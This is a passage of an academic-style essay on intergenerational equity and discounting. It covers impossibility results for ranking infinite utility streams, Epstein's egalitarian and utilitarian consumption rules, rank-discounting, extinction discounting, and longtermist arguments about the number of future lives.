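Arrow took the strong argument for discounting from Koopmans, whose postulates about rankings imply impatience. Chichilnisky and colleagues write that he accepted it "perhaps rather reluctantly", although in print he called it "a crushing answer" to the idea of equal weights. In his illustration, every generation receives the same income in goods that can't be stored. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields a small extra amount for every later generation, forever. Without discounting, the endless gains outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should keep investing more until it has given up almost everything.

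Arrow confined this illustration to planners who add up utilities. An egalitarian planner would invest nothing here, because any investment leaves the first generation with less than the rest. Koopmans may not have meant his results to apply to future generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that he was studying a consumer planning their own future, and that Diamond later argued against applying such results to the welfare of future generations.

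Later impossibility results don't assume continuity. As Asheim and colleagues report in *Infinite-horizon choice functions*, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula for scoring streams with real numbers satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. To see why, assign each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, using up all the fractions. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) give one unit to each generation whose fraction is below r and nothing to the others. Let B(r) be the same stream with one more generation receiving a unit. By strong Pareto, B(r) scores higher than A(r). If s is larger than r, A(s) provides for infinitely many generations that A(r) leaves out. A(s) therefore scores higher than B(r), if necessary after swapping two generations in B(r), which doesn't change its score under finite anonymity. So the gaps between the scores of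 A(r) and B(r) never overlap for different values of r. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such scoring is possible.

Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions do exist, but according to Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, nobody can describe one explicitly.

Epstein's *Intergenerational preference orderings* shows that standard axioms conflict with the requirement that every constant consumption stream be worse than some stream that starts lower. If a ranking violates this requirement, there is some constant level of consumption from which no sacrifice by the first generation counts as an improvement, however large the later gains.

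Epstein cites this result in his paper on consumption rules, and one of the two rules he derives there satisfies the requirement. In the doubling economy with η = 2, the utilitarian rule gives the first generation 29.3 units, although every generation could have 50. By homogeneity, the rule divides consumption in the same proportions at every other level of wealth.

Consumption rules can avoid the impossibility results because they only choose from feasible sets. Asheim and colleagues show that this works in any economy that always has an efficient constant stream, not just those with a linear budget. Chichilnisky and colleagues compare such restrictions to limiting voters' preferences, a known way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. Majority rule can fail to produce a coherent ranking if voters may have any preferences, but with an odd number of voters it produces one when everyone's preferences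 have a single peak along the same line.

Most arguments about discounting, however, concern a single project, such as a dam or a carbon tax, in a society that isn't following anyone's ideal plan. A rule that picks only the best feasible stream may not settle which of two flawed plans a government should prefer. A ranking of all streams is still either incomplete or compromises on equal treatment or on sensitivity to each generation's interests (Asheim 2010, *Intergenerational Equity*).

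### Does equal weight demand too much saving?

Rawls feared that utilitarianism might "demand heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for the benefit of much richer ones. Arrow thought it "not morally acceptable to demand excessively high savings rates of any one generation". In plausible models, undiscounted utilitarianism would require the present generation to save around 50 percent of national product. Asheim and Buchholz trace this commonly used figure to the economists Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler, who cite calculations by James Mirrlees and Sukhamoy Chakravarty.

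Discounting lowers that figure, but a more curved utility function can do the same job. In the two-generation economy, as shown earlier, (1, 4) is the best stream both with square-root utility and a discount factor of 1/2 and with logarithmic utility and a factor of 1, which means no discounting. (Asheim and Buchholz's working paper misprints the second factor as 0.)

Asheim and Buchholz prove that this holds far more generally. Their theorem covers economies with a linear technology, economies where capital has diminishing returns, and economies that also need an exhaustible resource. In all three, under conditions that make saving productive, any efficient stream that never declines is the unique undiscounted utilitarian optimum for some utility function.

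The proof constructs the function to fit the stream. Suppose someone in the doubling economy thinks the first generation should have 40 units and every later one 60, which uses up the 100 units available. Let each unit of consumption be worth 1.5 up to 40, 0.75 between 40 and 60, and nothing above 60. Taking a unit from the first generation loses 1.5 and gains nothing, because everyone else already has 60. Giving the first generation an extra unit gains 0.75 but takes two units from the second, which together are worth 1.5. Taking the extra unit from later generations instead loses even more.

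This answers Rawls and Arrow, but Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge a drawback. If a suitable utility function can justify any efficient, non-declining stream, then undiscounted utilitarianism as a class excludes only what efficiency and equal treatment already exclude. The choice among the remaining streams depends entirely on the utility function, and they doubt that ethical axioms alone can determine its shape.

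Epstein's axioms narrow the choice considerably. The utility function in the example fits one economy with one initial resource. A consumption rule has to cover many economies, and homogeneity in its stronger sense leaves only the logarithm and power functions. A planner then chooses a single number, η, and can no longer obtain the stream 40, 60, 60 and so on. In the doubling economy, where equal consumption would be 50, the choice looks like this:

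| η | Consumption of first generation | Growth per generation | Value of a small gain to someone half as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3 | 41% | 4 times as much |
| 4 | 40.5 | 19% | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 46.4 | 7% | 1,024 times as much |

Weighting generations equally therefore need not require a heavy sacrifice, but avoiding one requires strong inequality aversion. Applied to people alive today, an η of 10 would justify a small transfer to someone half as rich even if 99.9 percent of it were lost. This implication doesn't appear in Epstein's model because each generation consists of one person.

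Zuber and Asheim offer a different remedy, rank-discounted utilitarianism, which multiplies a generation's weight by β for each step up from the worst-off generation. They conclude that if later generations will be richer despite climate change, greater inequality aversion favors the gradual emission cuts recommended by William Nordhaus over the immediate action urged by Nicholas Stern. If climate change will leave later generations poorer, the discount rate on consumption should be negative, and strong action is again justified. Arrow thought in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on the rate of pure time discounting.

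Rank-discounting is neither of Epstein's two rules, so it should violate at least one of his axioms. It violates consistency in Thomson's sense. Suppose three generations face prices of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, the resource is 1.75, utility is logarithmic and β is 1/2. The best stream is (1, 2, 4). If the middle generation leaves with its 2 units, the last generation goes from third-worst off to second-worst off, and its weight rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Dividing the remaining resource again gives the other two generations 0.83 and 6.67 instead of 1 and 4. Ordinary discounting passes this test if each generation keeps its original weight, but it violates symmetry.

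### Longtermism and the number of future people

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that far-future effects matter most, both to how good our options are and to what we should do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives the main calculation. If humanity has even a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill consider two broad ways to affect that future: reducing the risk of premature extinction and influencing which lasting condition humanity ends up in if it survives.

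Epstein's rules offer more guidance for cases where humanity survives. The egalitarian rule protects later generations by forbidding anyone to consume so much that their successors get less, but it never requires anyone to accept less so that later people can be richer. The utilitarian rule does require this, as its rising consumption streams in the doubling economy showed.

Even so, neither rule justifies unlimited sacrifice to prevent distant harm. Suppose some damage would take 10 units from every generation from the tenth onward. In the doubling economy, society could fully make up the loss by setting aside about 0.02 units today, so neither rule would justify giving up more than that for prevention. With the fading returns considered earlier, the limit would be about 0.95 units. Asheim and Buchholz accordingly say that their analysis is not an argument against discounting consumption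 in cost-benefit analysis, even for long-term environmental policy. This reasoning assumes that saving can make up for the damage, which it can't always do.

A discount rate is also not enough to value large losses. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* points out that valuing consumption by its marginal utility is appropriate only for very small changes in wealth. At (1, 4), the logarithmic planner gives small changes in generation 2's consumption a weight of one quarter. At that weight, losing 3 of its 4 units would reduce utility by 0.75, but the actual reduction is 1.39.

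The model can't address extinction, because the number of generations is fixed and nothing is uncertain. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, so every generation adds a negative number to the total, however rich it is. Taken literally, this means an additional generation would always make things worse. Adding 0.1 to everyone's utility would make any generation with more than 10 units count as a gain. This constant has no effect on how to divide resources among a fixed list of generations, so Epstein's axioms give no reason to choose one constant over another, but the value of survival depends on it. The egalitarian rule doesn't help either. In the doubling economy, a single generation could have 100 units, two could have 66.7 each, and an endless line gets 50 each, so judging futures by their equal share would favor the shortest.

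Chichilnisky and colleagues include the risk of extinction in their model and treat never existing as a possible outcome for a person. They propose "extinction discounting", which weights each generation's utility by the probability that the generation will exist. Everyone who comes into existence then counts equally. Expected total utility is well defined if the expected number of people is finite and utility is bounded above and below. Bounded utility conflicts with homogeneity as defined earlier, because the logarithm and the power functions are all unbounded in at least one direction.

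Extinction discounting looks like pure time discounting in a formula, but the reasons for it and the plausible rates are different. A pure time discount of 1 percent a year gives people living 500 years from now 0.7 percent of the weight of people today, compared with 61 percent for an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year.

A rate this small resolves the problem raised by Arrow's strong argument but barely affects the one raised by his weak argument. If a generation lasts thirty years, a 0.1 percent yearly risk gives each generation a 97 percent chance of being followed by another. In the doubling economy with η = 2, the first generation's consumption rises only from 29.3 to 30.3. The logarithmic planner now has a best stream, which did not exist before, but it gives the first generation just 3 of the 100 units.

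Chichilnisky and colleagues allow that extinction may be "partly subject to human influence". If so, the probabilities of survival are not just weights, because raising them is also worth spending resources on. The value of raising them depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and eliminating the risk for one year adds only one year to that. The gain would be the same at a constant 1 percent or 0.01 percent, because a lower risk means a longer future but also less danger to remove.

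At ten billion lives per century, 1,000 years would contain 100 billion lives, a thousandth of the longtermist figure of 100 trillion. For humanity to have a 0.1 percent chance of surviving a billion years, the yearly risk of extinction must average about seven in a billion. This century could still be dangerous, but only if near-perfect safety followed. Reaching 100 trillion therefore requires some chance that humanity will become extremely safe, in addition to treating generations equally.

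Some critics reject giving all generations equal weight. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) defends "discounting for kinship", which holds that people may care more about generations closer to their own, much as parents may favor their children. Mogensen noted in a talk that Stern, who opposes most pure time discounting, had called this the only ethical argument for it "that has some traction". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also think that moral concern should decline with time, citing equality and special duties among their reasons. Epstein's symmetry axiom can't refute either view, because it describes a planner who belongs to no generation, and partiality concerns what people within a generation may do.

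Other critics accept equal weights but doubt that enough small benefits can add up to an overriding duty. Greaves and MacAskill rely on the Stakes Principle, roughly that when enough is at stake, we ought to do close to the best we can. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that this principle is where their attempt to accommodate moral views that limit such adding up fails. Epstein's two rules differ in a similar way. In Arrow's illustration, endless small gains outweigh the near-total loss of one generation's income under the undiscounted utilitarian rule, but never under the egalitarian rule.

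Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, adds the difficulty that our choices affect who will be born, so people living in a worse future might never have existed in a better one. He compares this to a woman who could have a happier child by waiting to conceive. Waiting might be better, but he argues that she isn't obliged to wait. Epstein's model treats generation 10 as the same people whatever earlier generations do, so giving it less always looks like a loss to someone.
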